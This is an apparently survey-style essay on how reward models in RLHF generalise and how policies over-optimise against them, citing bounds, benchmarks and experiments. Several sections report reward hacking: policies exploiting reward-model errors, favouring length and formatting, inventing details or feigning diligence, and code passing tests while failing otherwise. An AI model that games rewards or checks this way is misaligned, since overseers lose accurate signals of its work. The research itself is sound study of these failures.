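Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory explains why huge networks can learn from limited data. A learner can keep every function available but penalise the complicated ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His running example is a polynomial with a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$ and $\gamma > 1$. Both $x$ and $x^5$ pass through the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), but with $\gamma = 2$ the penalty is 2 for $x$ and 32 for $x^5$. In his experiment, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, on all three problems and at every sample size.

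The mathematics behind this gives each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before anyone looks at the data, with the weights summing to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ independent examples, every function satisfies

$$\text{error on new examples} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}} .$$

If $P(h)$ favours functions that fit in a small file, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about 0.69 times the file size in bits. This term depends only on the function that training found, whereas VC dimension depends on every function the network could represent. According to Wilson, earlier work used a bound of this type to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error below 16.6% for an image classifier with millions of parameters.

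For reward models the bound has a useful feature, which is that the weights $P(h)$ can depend on anything fixed before the preference data arrive. That includes the pretrained language model. One then has to store only the change that preference training makes to it. With a million comparisons and 99% confidence, the bound gives:

| What one has to store | Size in bits | Added to the training error |
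|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights at 16 bits each | 128 billion | 211 (no guarantee) |
| An adapter with 8.4 million weights at 16 bits | 134 million | 6.8 (no guarantee) |
| A change that compresses to 12.5 kilobytes | 100,000 | 0.19 |
| A change that compresses to 1.25 kilobytes | 10,000 | 0.06 |

A developer can find out which row applies by compressing the change and measuring the file, without assuming in advance that human preferences are simple. If preferences are not simple, either the training error stays high or the file grows, and the guarantee disappears. The guarantee also requires that the comparisons were not in the pretraining text, which is a real worry for public datasets, and it covers only new comparisons from the same source, judged by the same sort of annotator.

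### How pretraining changes what is easy to learn

How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. A short program can compute which of two responses is longer, but a program written from scratch to compute which is more accurate would have to contain a large part of human knowledge. A pretrained network already contains much of that knowledge, so learning to prefer the accurate response may need only a small change to the weights.

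The mechanism is simplest when training adjusts only the final linear layer. The score is then $w\cdot g$, where $g$ is the list of features the pretrained network computes for a response and $w$ is the list of learned weights. Let $\Delta$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. A training step on that pair adds a multiple of $\Delta$ to $w$, so it changes the score gap of any other pair, with feature difference $\Delta'$, in proportion to $\Delta\cdot\Delta'$. If the network represents "correct" in the same way for chemistry and history, training on a comparison of chemistry answers also improves the ranking of history answers. If the features of different topics had nothing in common, $\Delta\cdot\Delta'$ would be zero and the reward model would only memorise.

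Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, derive a similar formula for DPO and bound the error of a model whose features have such structure. They assume $K$ separate values, such as risk-aversion, each with its own direction in the network's features, at right angles to the others. They also assume that statements that agree with a value cluster on one side and those that disagree cluster on the other. With $Q$ examples per cluster, the share of new examples that the trained model gets wrong is at most $2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$. For 10 values, this bound falls below 5% at about 880 examples per cluster, and for 1,000 values at only about 1,110.

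That is far from needing a fresh sample for every possible context, but the theorem doesn't support these specific sample sizes. It holds with probability at least $1-8KQ^{9/4}e^{-s}$, where $s$ is at most $Q^{3/4}/256$. At $K=10$ and $Q=880$ this lower bound is about minus 180 million, and it stays below zero, where it guarantees nothing, until $Q$ reaches roughly 160,000. The required sample size still grows slowly with the number of values. Im and Li checked the assumption about directions on a set of personality statements and found it roughly true there.

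*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of what pretraining supplies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model as a reward model on votes from public forums, using 800,000 pairs per forum. When trained on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the model predicted people's choices between chatbot answers with 62.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When trained on votes from the site's mathematics board alone, it reached 62.9%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the two versions scored 84.4% and 83.3%. Votes on mathematics contain hardly any information about chat, so the network must have relied on features it already had to apply what it learned to chat. It could have learned to favor quality, but it could also have learned to favor length or tidy formatting.

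*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted anonymously to ICLR 2026, compares two ways of training language models to summarise posts. One trains the model directly on human comparisons. The other fits a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same weights, and trains the language model with it. The reward model cannot add information about what people prefer, yet for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using one raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged better than human-written ones from 49.7% to 56.1%. The paper's favoured explanation is that judging a summary is a simpler function than writing one, so it can be learned more accurately from the same data. If that is right, reward models benefit more from simplicity bias than policies do.

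### What large preference datasets have achieved

Wang and colleagues went on to train networks of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. They tracked the log loss on 12 other test sets as the number of training pairs grew:

| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Rejecting a well-written answer with a planted error | Loss falls steadily at every size |
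| Objective | Picking the correct solution in maths, code or science | Falls on all six sets at 72 billion parameters, mixed at 7 billion, no useful gain at 1.5 billion |
| Subjective | Predicting the votes of chatbot users | No steady improvement at any size |

At 7 billion parameters, the loss on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose with more training. More comparisons help with correctness only if the network already has enough knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones.

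Wang and colleagues suspect that scores on the subjective tests did not improve because the larger models gave less weight to length and formatting, which many chatbot users still favour. When they adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one, but more training pairs still did not help, which they leave as an open question. Forum voters and chatbot users may want different things, in which case the extra pairs trained the models toward the wrong target.

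They then fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on other people's preference datasets, with and without the forum votes first:

| Accuracy on | 7,000 pairs | 7,000, after forum votes | 800,000 pairs | 800,000, after forum votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 69.9% | 77.2% | 79.4% | 83.0% |
| Code | 60.8% | 69.3% | 72.2% | 73.5% |
| Hard science questions | 57.7% | 59.6% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
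| Chatbot users' votes | 64.8% | 66.7% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, or somewhat more here because the scores include a fitted adjustment for length and formatting. The forum votes help most when there are few other comparisons, as one would expect of an inductive bias. Even without them, a network with 72 billion parameters reached 70% on maths solutions after training on 7,000 comparisons, although the VC-based count of comparisons needed for such a network is in the billions. On the hard science questions, it was still closer to guessing than to reliability after 800,000 comparisons.

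The largest curated dataset of 2025 tells a similar story about size. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public preference pairs, kept 26 million, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Four of them, all built on the Qwen3 language models, scored as follows:

| Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot users' votes | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
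|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | about 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 billion | 85.2% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 74.4% | 67.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 90.3% | 68.3% | 67.6% | 78.7% | 72.9% |
| 4 billion | 93.4% | 75.5% | 69.5% | 81.6% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 93.7% | 78.2% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |

RewardBench 2 is harder than its predecessor because on most prompts the reward model must rank one right answer above three wrong ones. It also showed the largest gain with model size, almost 17 points. Accuracy on chatbot users' votes rose by only about 5 points, which could mean that the reward models miss much of what people want, or that people disagree too much for any rule to do much better. Accuracy on JudgeBench, which uses difficult pairs of answers in areas such as coding, did not improve steadily with size.

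Data quality seems to have mattered as much as model size. The smallest model averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks, against 71.2 for the same company's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. But people labelled only a small part of the 26 million pairs. Language models labelled many of the rest, guided by human-checked examples. If an earlier reward model confidently agreed with a pair's existing label, the procedure kept the pair without further checking. So these reward models learned partly to predict the judgements of other models.

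### Simple rules that are wrong

"Prefer the longer answer" is a very simple rule, so a bias towards simplicity can favour it over the truth. Wang and colleagues tested their reward model on held-out pairs from forum votes, split by whether the chosen answer was the longer one. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% where it was shorter. Accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs then rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, while accuracy on the longer-answer pairs stayed about level.

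The linear picture explains the order of events. Suppose the chosen answer is always correct and is the longer one in 70% of pairs, and the network represents length twice as strongly as correctness. The feature differences, written as (correctness, length), are then (1, 2) in most pairs and (1, −2) in the rest, so the average is (1, 0.8). For a pair whose correct answer is shorter, the first step changes the gap in proportion to $1\times1 - 2\times0.8 = -0.6$, so the gap moves in the wrong direction. Once the reward model ranks the majority pairs well, they have smaller gradients, and the minority pairs gradually reduce the weight on length. Without minority pairs in the dataset, training would not have corrected the reliance on length.

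A reward model can still reward some surface features after a lot of training. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a small open reward model before and after training on a dataset of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. They had a language model mark each text for features such as "harmless" and "eloquent", then estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, as the developers intended, but eloquence still added 0.81, down from 1.40. Rewriting texts in a more positive tone also made the reward model more likely to disagree with the annotators.

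After this training, the reward model still ranked the rejected text higher in 26% of the pairs. It had ranked 18% wrong before training too, and the other 8% right. Disagreement among annotators could explain these errors, which Revel and colleagues read as resistance to human values. If annotators are as divided as the 73 to 27 split in the Rayleigh example, even a perfect reward model would disagree with about 27% of individual choices. In the pairs that stayed wrong, the language model that marked the features agreed with the annotators only 34% of the time. Either the annotators made mistakes there, or the two models share a bias, and we can't tell which from the dataset alone.

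The eloquence bonus shows that a reward model can retain preferences from its starting point, in this case an earlier reward model trained on other data. A base language model may pass on its preferences in the same way where the comparisons provide little information. This would be hard to notice by comparing reward models with each other, because 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench came from the same base model or had very similar training data, according to Liu and colleagues.

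Equal test scores don't guarantee that reward models learned the same thing. An older reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 93.1% on RewardBench, and a newer one with 3 billion scored 93.0%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style can outweigh substance, the older model scored 64.7% and the newer one 81.1%, so they must disagree on at least 16% of the comparisons. Across 31 open reward models, Liu and colleagues found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 brought no consistent gain on other tests.

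### Values and mistakes in the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a better notion of simplicity would not separate what people value from the mistakes they make, even for an observer who can predict everything a person does. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents the values, and a planner $p$, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the errors. The observer sees only the behaviour $p(R)$.

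The annotators who choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 73% of the time may, as before, either value confidence or value truth and let confidence mislead them. Once the planner can be anything, two stranger explanations fit equally well:

- They value nothing, and the choices are a habit.
- They dislike confidence, and tend to pick what they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and reason as follows:

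1. A short program can compute the behaviour from any correct pair by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. Given the behaviour, a few more lines of program are enough to write down certain absurd pairs. One has a reward of zero and a planner that always produces this behaviour. Another has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that simply takes the best-rewarded action.
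3. So these absurd pairs are among the simplest.
4. The pair that people would find reasonable also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, so it is probably longer.

Negating both the planner and the reward also leaves the behaviour the same and barely changes the description length, so simplicity cannot even distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

Step 4 is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann say. In support, they point to how much detail is needed to describe real biases, people's disagreements about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple method. Steps 1 to 3 depend on using a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the correct pair could have the shortest description.

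Reward modelling avoids the most absurd pairs of planner and reward by fixing the planner in advance. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people choose the answer with the higher reward more often. This rules out the explanations that people's values are the reverse of what they choose, or that their choices are habits that reflect no values. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because behaviour alone cannot justify them. The Bradley-Terry assumption is easy to adopt and mostly sensible, but it counts every systematic mistake as a value.

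People write a lot about being misled, so a network pretrained on that writing may well represent the difference between an answer that is true and one that only sounds true. The reasonable pair could then be short to describe for that network. This would be a good reply to step 4 if we also assume that people mostly mean what they write about their values.

Ordinary preference training would not select the correct scores when annotators usually prefer a confident wrong answer. An inductive bias decides between functions that fit the data equally well, and here the correct scores fit worse. If annotators pick the wrong answer 73% of the time, a reward model that predicts this has an average log loss of 0.58, while one that ranks the correct answer higher by the same margin has a loss of 1.04. A strong prior toward the correct scores might outweigh a few such comparisons but not thousands,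 so a larger dataset makes the reward model worse.

### Testing whether the bias fits the target

An inductive bias improves on the worst case only for targets that it favours. The majority learner was right 94% of the time because most of the weight was on 1111 and 0000. If that weight moved to 1110 and 0001, the same learner would be right 6% of the time. The claim that pretraining gives reward models a useful bias therefore needs evidence about the preferences in question, and a developer can collect some.

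The simplest way to measure what pretraining contributed is to train the same network from random weights on the same comparisons and see how much held-out accuracy changes. A second check uses pairs in which a plausible shortcut and the target disagree, such as a short correct answer and a long wrong one. A thousand such pairs are enough to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points, and so to distinguish 57% from chance. Holding out whole subjects, as in the experiment with the mathematics board, shows whether the bias extends beyond the training topics, especially if the test pairs are matched for length.

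Comparing many candidate reward models on one held-out set is fairly safe. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if the best of 100 million models were chosen using 20,000 examples, its accuracy on new examples would, with 99% probability, be less than 3.4 percentage points below its measured accuracy.

Developers can also train reward models from unrelated base models and look at where they disagree. Suppose two of them are each wrong on 10% of pairs and disagree on 12%. Exactly one is wrong in each disagreement, so each model is wrong on half of the disagreements, or 6% of pairs. The other 4% are pairs that both models get wrong, and comparing the two won't find those errors. That share is likely to be larger if the models have the same base model.

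All of these checks need labels that are closer to the target than the training labels are. Liu and colleagues had annotators look up facts with a search engine and have code executed before judging it, which reduces the advantage of answers that only sound right. Wang and colleagues found that adjusting for style changed trained annotators' ratings little, unlike chatbot users' votes. When even careful judges cannot check an answer, accuracy on their labels cannot show whether a reward model tracks the truth or what convinces the judges.

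## When a policy is optimised against the reward model

The fourth premise of the survival argument, that optimisation brings the worst case back, is the strongest because it doesn't require anyone to tamper with the data. The accuracy figures for reward models given so far come from responses collected independently of the reward model. During training, the policy writes the responses, and each step makes the kinds that score well more frequent, whether or not they deserve those scores.

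### One bad response in 10,000

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The developer draws $n$ responses from the original policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad but the reward model scores it above all the others. A held-out test of 2,000 comparisons contains 4,000 responses, and there is a 67% chance that none of them is of this kind. Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the sample includes one, which happens with probability $1-(1-10^{-4})^n$:

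| Responses sampled | Chance of returning a bad one | Divergence from the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 1.8 nats |
| 256 | 2.5% | 4.5 nats |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.2 nats |

The last column is the KL divergence, which is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The reward model and its average error on the original policy's responses are the same in every row.

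With 16 samples the problem is minor, and few developers would pay for 10,000 samples per prompt. But best-of-n is an inefficient way to reach the bad response, because most of its divergence comes from changing the probabilities of ordinary responses. A policy that moved probability only to the bad response could produce it 26% of the time with the same divergence as best-of-16, 1.8 nats.

### When a small average error allows a large loss

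A reward model that is right about most responses meets the average-error standard for approximate targets. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and co-authors, examines how small expected error can coexist with large regret. An elementary argument shows when this can happen and when enough accuracy rules it out.

Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 1, except one response $z$, whose true reward is 0. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives $z$ 1.01. If $z$ has probability $q$ in the data, the expected error is $1.01q$, which approaches 0 as $q$ does. But the policy with the highest score always writes $z$, so its regret is 1. This failure requires that $z$ be rare in the data, that it outscore every good response, and that nothing stop the policy from always writing it.

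Removing the last condition gives a guarantee. Suppose a policy can write each response at most $C$ times as often as the data source did, and let $\varepsilon$ be the expected error on that source.

1. On the responses of any allowed policy, the expected error is at most $C\varepsilon$, because each response counts at most $C$ times as much as before.
2. Let $\pi^*$ be the allowed policy with the highest true reward and $\hat\pi$ the one with the highest score. The average score of each is within $C\varepsilon$ of its true reward.
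3. $\hat\pi$ scores at least as high as $\pi^*$, so its true reward is at most $2C\varepsilon$ lower.

Best-of-$n$ never makes a response more than $n$ times as likely, so by the same reasoning it loses at most $2n\varepsilon$ compared with choosing by the true reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the average error is 0.001, best-of-16 loses at most 0.032. For best-of-10,000 the bound is 20, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

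If every possible response has probability at least $p$ in the data, $C$ cannot exceed $1/p$, and a sufficiently accurate reward model prevents large regret even when the policy is unconstrained. With ten equally likely replies, an average error of 0.005 keeps the regret below 0.1. In open-ended text, a single 1,000-token response may have a probability of $10^{-301}$, so the average error needed to prevent large regret this way would be too small to measure.

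### Why the score can rise while quality falls

Under the KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the best policy for a score $\hat r$ is a reweighted version of the original policy $\pi_0$, called an exponential tilt:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda \hat r(y)}, \qquad \lambda = 1/\beta.$$

A larger $\lambda$ means more pressure to score highly. For any quantity $f$ that one can measure on a response, differentiating gives

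$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[f] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(f, \hat r).$$

If $f$ is the score itself, the right-hand side is a variance, so the average score never falls as the pressure rises. The right-hand side can be negative if $f$ is the true reward, and Gaikwad uses this formula to describe a proxy that improves while true value stalls or falls. Gaikwad tilts the distribution of prompts, which a policy does not choose, but the calculation is the same for the responses to one prompt.

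The covariance is computed under the tilted policy, so it changes as optimisation proceeds. Suppose half of the original policy's responses are useless (score 0, true reward 0), one in 10,000 is harmful (score 2, true reward −1), and the rest are good (score 1, true reward 1).

| $\lambda$ | Average score | Average true reward | Share of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01% |
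| 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 1.07 | 0.85 | 7.5% |
| 8 | 1.37 | 0.25 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.82 | −0.63 | 82% |

At the start, the covariance between score and true reward is about 0.25, so optimising harder raises the true reward. Beyond about $\lambda = 4$ it lowers the true reward instead, which a test on the original policy's responses would not show.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the covariance formula in 54 training runs. They edited a reward model to raise or lower its scores for features such as headings and lists. Before training, they measured how each feature covaried with the change in score on the current policy's responses. Excluding two edits that made responses run to the length limit, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast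 had a consistent sign. The covariances also accounted for 82% of the changes in headings, lists and length after 200 steps.

The same method was less reliable at predicting the gap between the score and quality, as measured by stronger reward models. After about 30 steps, the forecast ranked six edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the ranking had reversed, and the correlation was −0.77. Six edits is a small sample, but the reversal recurred in a replication and with a different training algorithm. It did not occur with replacement reward models trained on more data.

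### What experiments have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' responses.

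The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the peak quality and quadruples the KL divergence at which quality starts to fall. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more comparisons also reduced overoptimisation, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

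This experiment supports the survival argument quite strongly. The gold labels were consistent and the responses came from an ordinary policy, so neither a confused annotator nor an adversary caused the decline. As Gao and colleagues point out, the experiment leaves out the further errors that arise when annotators misjudge what they want.

The same pattern has since appeared with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

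The newest measurements show a milder effect. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models that rank 80% of held-out pairs correctly. Two of the much larger Skywork reward models built by Liu and colleagues supplied the gold score. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the smaller reward models' scores had no matching gain in gold score. But the gold score mostly levelled off, and its largest fall from its peak was 0.10 standard deviations. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had set to zero in their main experiments.

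More data helped here as well. With best-of-64 sampling, 42% of the score gain was not matched by a gain in the gold model's score when reward models were trained on 5,000 pairs. That share fell to 25% at 20,000 pairs and 17% at 80,000.

Average scores may not show what the policies learned to do. Wang, Du and colleagues asked them about 300 things that do not exist, including studies, laws and towns. Policies trained against one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, while those trained against the other did so in only 17% and 30%. But the second group also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up instead. The two reward models had the same accuracy on held-out pairs, but one rewarded confident detail and the other rewarded a show of diligence, and neither reward depended on checking the facts.

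### Why accuracy does not predict the result of training

Training can also be slow with a reward model that misranks nothing. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while a much less accurate one makes it fast.

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders responses, but the training signal depends on the gaps between their scores. If a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, the update towards the better one is proportional to the difference in their scores. A gap of 0.01 therefore trains the policy 100 times more slowly than a gap of 1. Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this if all gaps were equally small, but it does not help when the large gaps occur only for responses the policy almost never writes.

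Razin and colleagues measure the useful gaps by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound on the time by a factor of 10.

They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, again with a strong reward model as the ground truth. Some reward models learned from comparisons of the policy's own responses, and others from responses in a public dataset. Another was the ground truth itself, with the differences between its scores reduced but their order unchanged.

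| Comparisons from the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the public dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Half | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| All | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them artificial, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with success. They also found that a less accurate model may lose its early lead, because the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall.

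The first row of the table matters most for the dispute. A developer who tested that reward model only on the public dataset would report 76% accuracy, but even before any optimisation it is right 59% of the time on the responses it has to score during training.

How much accuracy matters also depends on the optimisation method. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order in which the reward model ranks responses, so a perfectly accurate model is always optimal. If the model is imperfect, its average accuracy can mislead there too, as in the example of the reward model that ranked 80% of pairs correctly but always chose the worst of ten responses.

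### Keeping the policy close to where it started

Developers usually counter overoptimisation with a KL penalty, which relies on the original policy being decent and rarely writing the responses that the reward model overrates. If one response scores $\Delta$ higher than another, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the original odds of the first relative to the second by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For example, if the original policy writes a bad response once in 10,000 times, and that response scores 1 higher than all the others, which are tied, the best policy writes it 1.5% of the time at $\beta = 0.2$ but 69% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. A safe value of $\beta$ depends on the size and rarity of the worst error, and the developer knows neither.

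Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Wang, Du and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, $\beta$, in single runs. The gold score fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations at $\beta = 0.001$ and by at most 0.007 at $\beta = 0.01$ and $0.05$. So the penalty seems to prevent a decline, but it also keeps the policy away from good responses that the original policy rarely wrote.

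Some of the protection may come from incomplete training rather than the penalty. At $\beta = 0.005$, the formula for the best policy implies a coefficient of $1/\beta = 200$ on each covariance, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured coefficients between 41 and 49 after 200 steps. When they trained for longer, the response to a price rise levelled off as if $\beta$ were about 0.003 to 0.007 larger.

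### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar responses

A pessimistic reward model gives a response a low score when the data don't determine how good it is. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train one in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* by continuing to train a reward model against best-of-n sampling. At each step, best-of-n picks the responses that the reward model scores highest, and training lowers their scores relative to those of responses from a reference policy. A second term in the loss trains the reward model to keep predicting the recorded choices. If no comparison in the dataset involves anything like $z$, training can lower the score of $z$ without making any of these predictions worse.

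They prove that best-of-n with the resulting scores performs about as well as it would with any other reward model whose choices the dataset covers. The guarantee doesn't compare best-of-n with a policy that writes excellent responses of a kind missing from the data. Without a KL penalty, their method raised the share of best-of-n summaries judged better than human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2% on a standard summarisation task. That is a real improvement, although the human summaries still won most of the time.

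Other forms of pessimism have done worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a standard robust method, which optimises for the worst case within a range of possibilities, reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary training. Wang, Du and colleagues scored each response with two reward models and used the lower score, so that a bad response would score highly only if both models overrated it. The judges preferred the resulting policy's responses to those from before training 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training, and the responses became much longer. Both reward models tended to overrate long responses in the main experiments, which may explain the result.

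Pessimism works only where gaps in what the reward model has learned can be detected, either from missing data or from disagreement between reward models. It does not correct a mistake that annotators make consistently, because if it lowered the score of the wrong answer they prefer, the loss term that protects predictions would raise it again.

### Asking again about the policy's own responses

Optimisation makes an error easier to find. Twenty responses from the original policy have a 0.2% chance of including the one-in-10,000 bad response. If training has raised its frequency to 26%, twenty new responses have a 99.8% chance of including it. A developer who then collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model can correct the error, if the annotators recognise it.

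*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Fresh comparisons should catch this kind of error, because anyone who read a few outputs of a policy trained on those scores would presumably notice the apologies. The paper proposes an automatic alternative, in which the reward model adapts to changes in the policy's internal states during training.

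Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that covering the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$ compared with a single round. Going from one round to three should then help as much as going from three to nine. This assumes that the fitted constants stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated repeated rounds with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

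A developer with access to a better but more expensive judge can also check some responses during training. Wang, Du and colleagues call these checks audits. An audited response receives the gold score instead of the reward model's score, minus a fine if the reward model overrated it by more than a set tolerance. They chose the fines so that the audit probability times the fine was the same in every condition below that uses fines.

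| Training | Share of responses judged better than before training |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| 2% of responses audited, large fines | 67.2% |
| 5% audited, no fines | 68.0% |
| 20% audited, small fines | 71.4% |
| Audits where two reward models disagree most, about 5% planned | 73.1% |
| No audits, penalty for length | 60.4% |

Frequent small fines worked better than rare large ones, partly because a rare large fine lets a few responses dominate a training step. The targeted audits checked more responses than planned, 8.2% instead of 5%, and were about as effective per audit as random ones. The length penalty did harm, although length was part of the problem. These results assume a judge that can tell good responses from bad ones. In the 2024 experiment by Jiaxin Wen and others, people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, and new comparisons from such people would confirm the error.

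### Rewards that a program can check

Developers can avoid a learned reward model where a program can check the answer, such as in mathematics with known solutions or code with tests. These verifiable rewards depend on the check capturing what people want. Code that returns the expected outputs for the test cases and nonsense for all other inputs passes the tests, so optimisation can exploit a bad check just as it exploits a bad reward model.

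Wang, Du and colleagues examined three series of published language models, each trained on preferences and then, in a final stage, on verifiable rewards without a reward model. The share of responses with formatting such as headings rose by 15 to 24 percentage points in the preference stage and stayed level in the final one. This is evidence that verifiable rewards don't increase the use of formatting, but the policies may still have exploited the checks themselves. Like correctness labels, verifiable rewards leave out tone and much else that people care about.

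### How far the optimiser resembles the theorems' adversary

The target is fixed by people's actual preferences, so the optimiser cannot choose it as the adversary in the theorems can. If the reward model correctly ranks every response the policy can reach, no amount of optimisation can make it wrong.

The optimiser also has no access to the true reward, so it searches for high scores rather than errors. Suppose response A has a score of 5 and a true reward of 5, while response B has a score of 4 and a true reward of −10. An adversary would choose B because its error is larger, but the optimiser selects A because its score is higher. A reward model can therefore contain large errors that do no damage, as long as a good response scores higher.

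Some reward model errors slow improvement without reversing it. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of any gain in score is real on average, and quality keeps rising however strongly one selects for the score. The declines they observed must therefore have had another cause, which they think is mainly that the policy produces responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the dataset but not beyond the lengths it contains.

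Training also samples a limited number of responses, while the theorems' adversary faces no such limit. Each run by Wang, Du and colleagues sampled 600 × 64 × 8, or about 307,000, responses. A kind of response that the original policy writes once in 10,000 times would turn up about 31 times even if the policy never changed. One that it writes once in a billion times would almost certainly not turn up, so training could not reinforce it.

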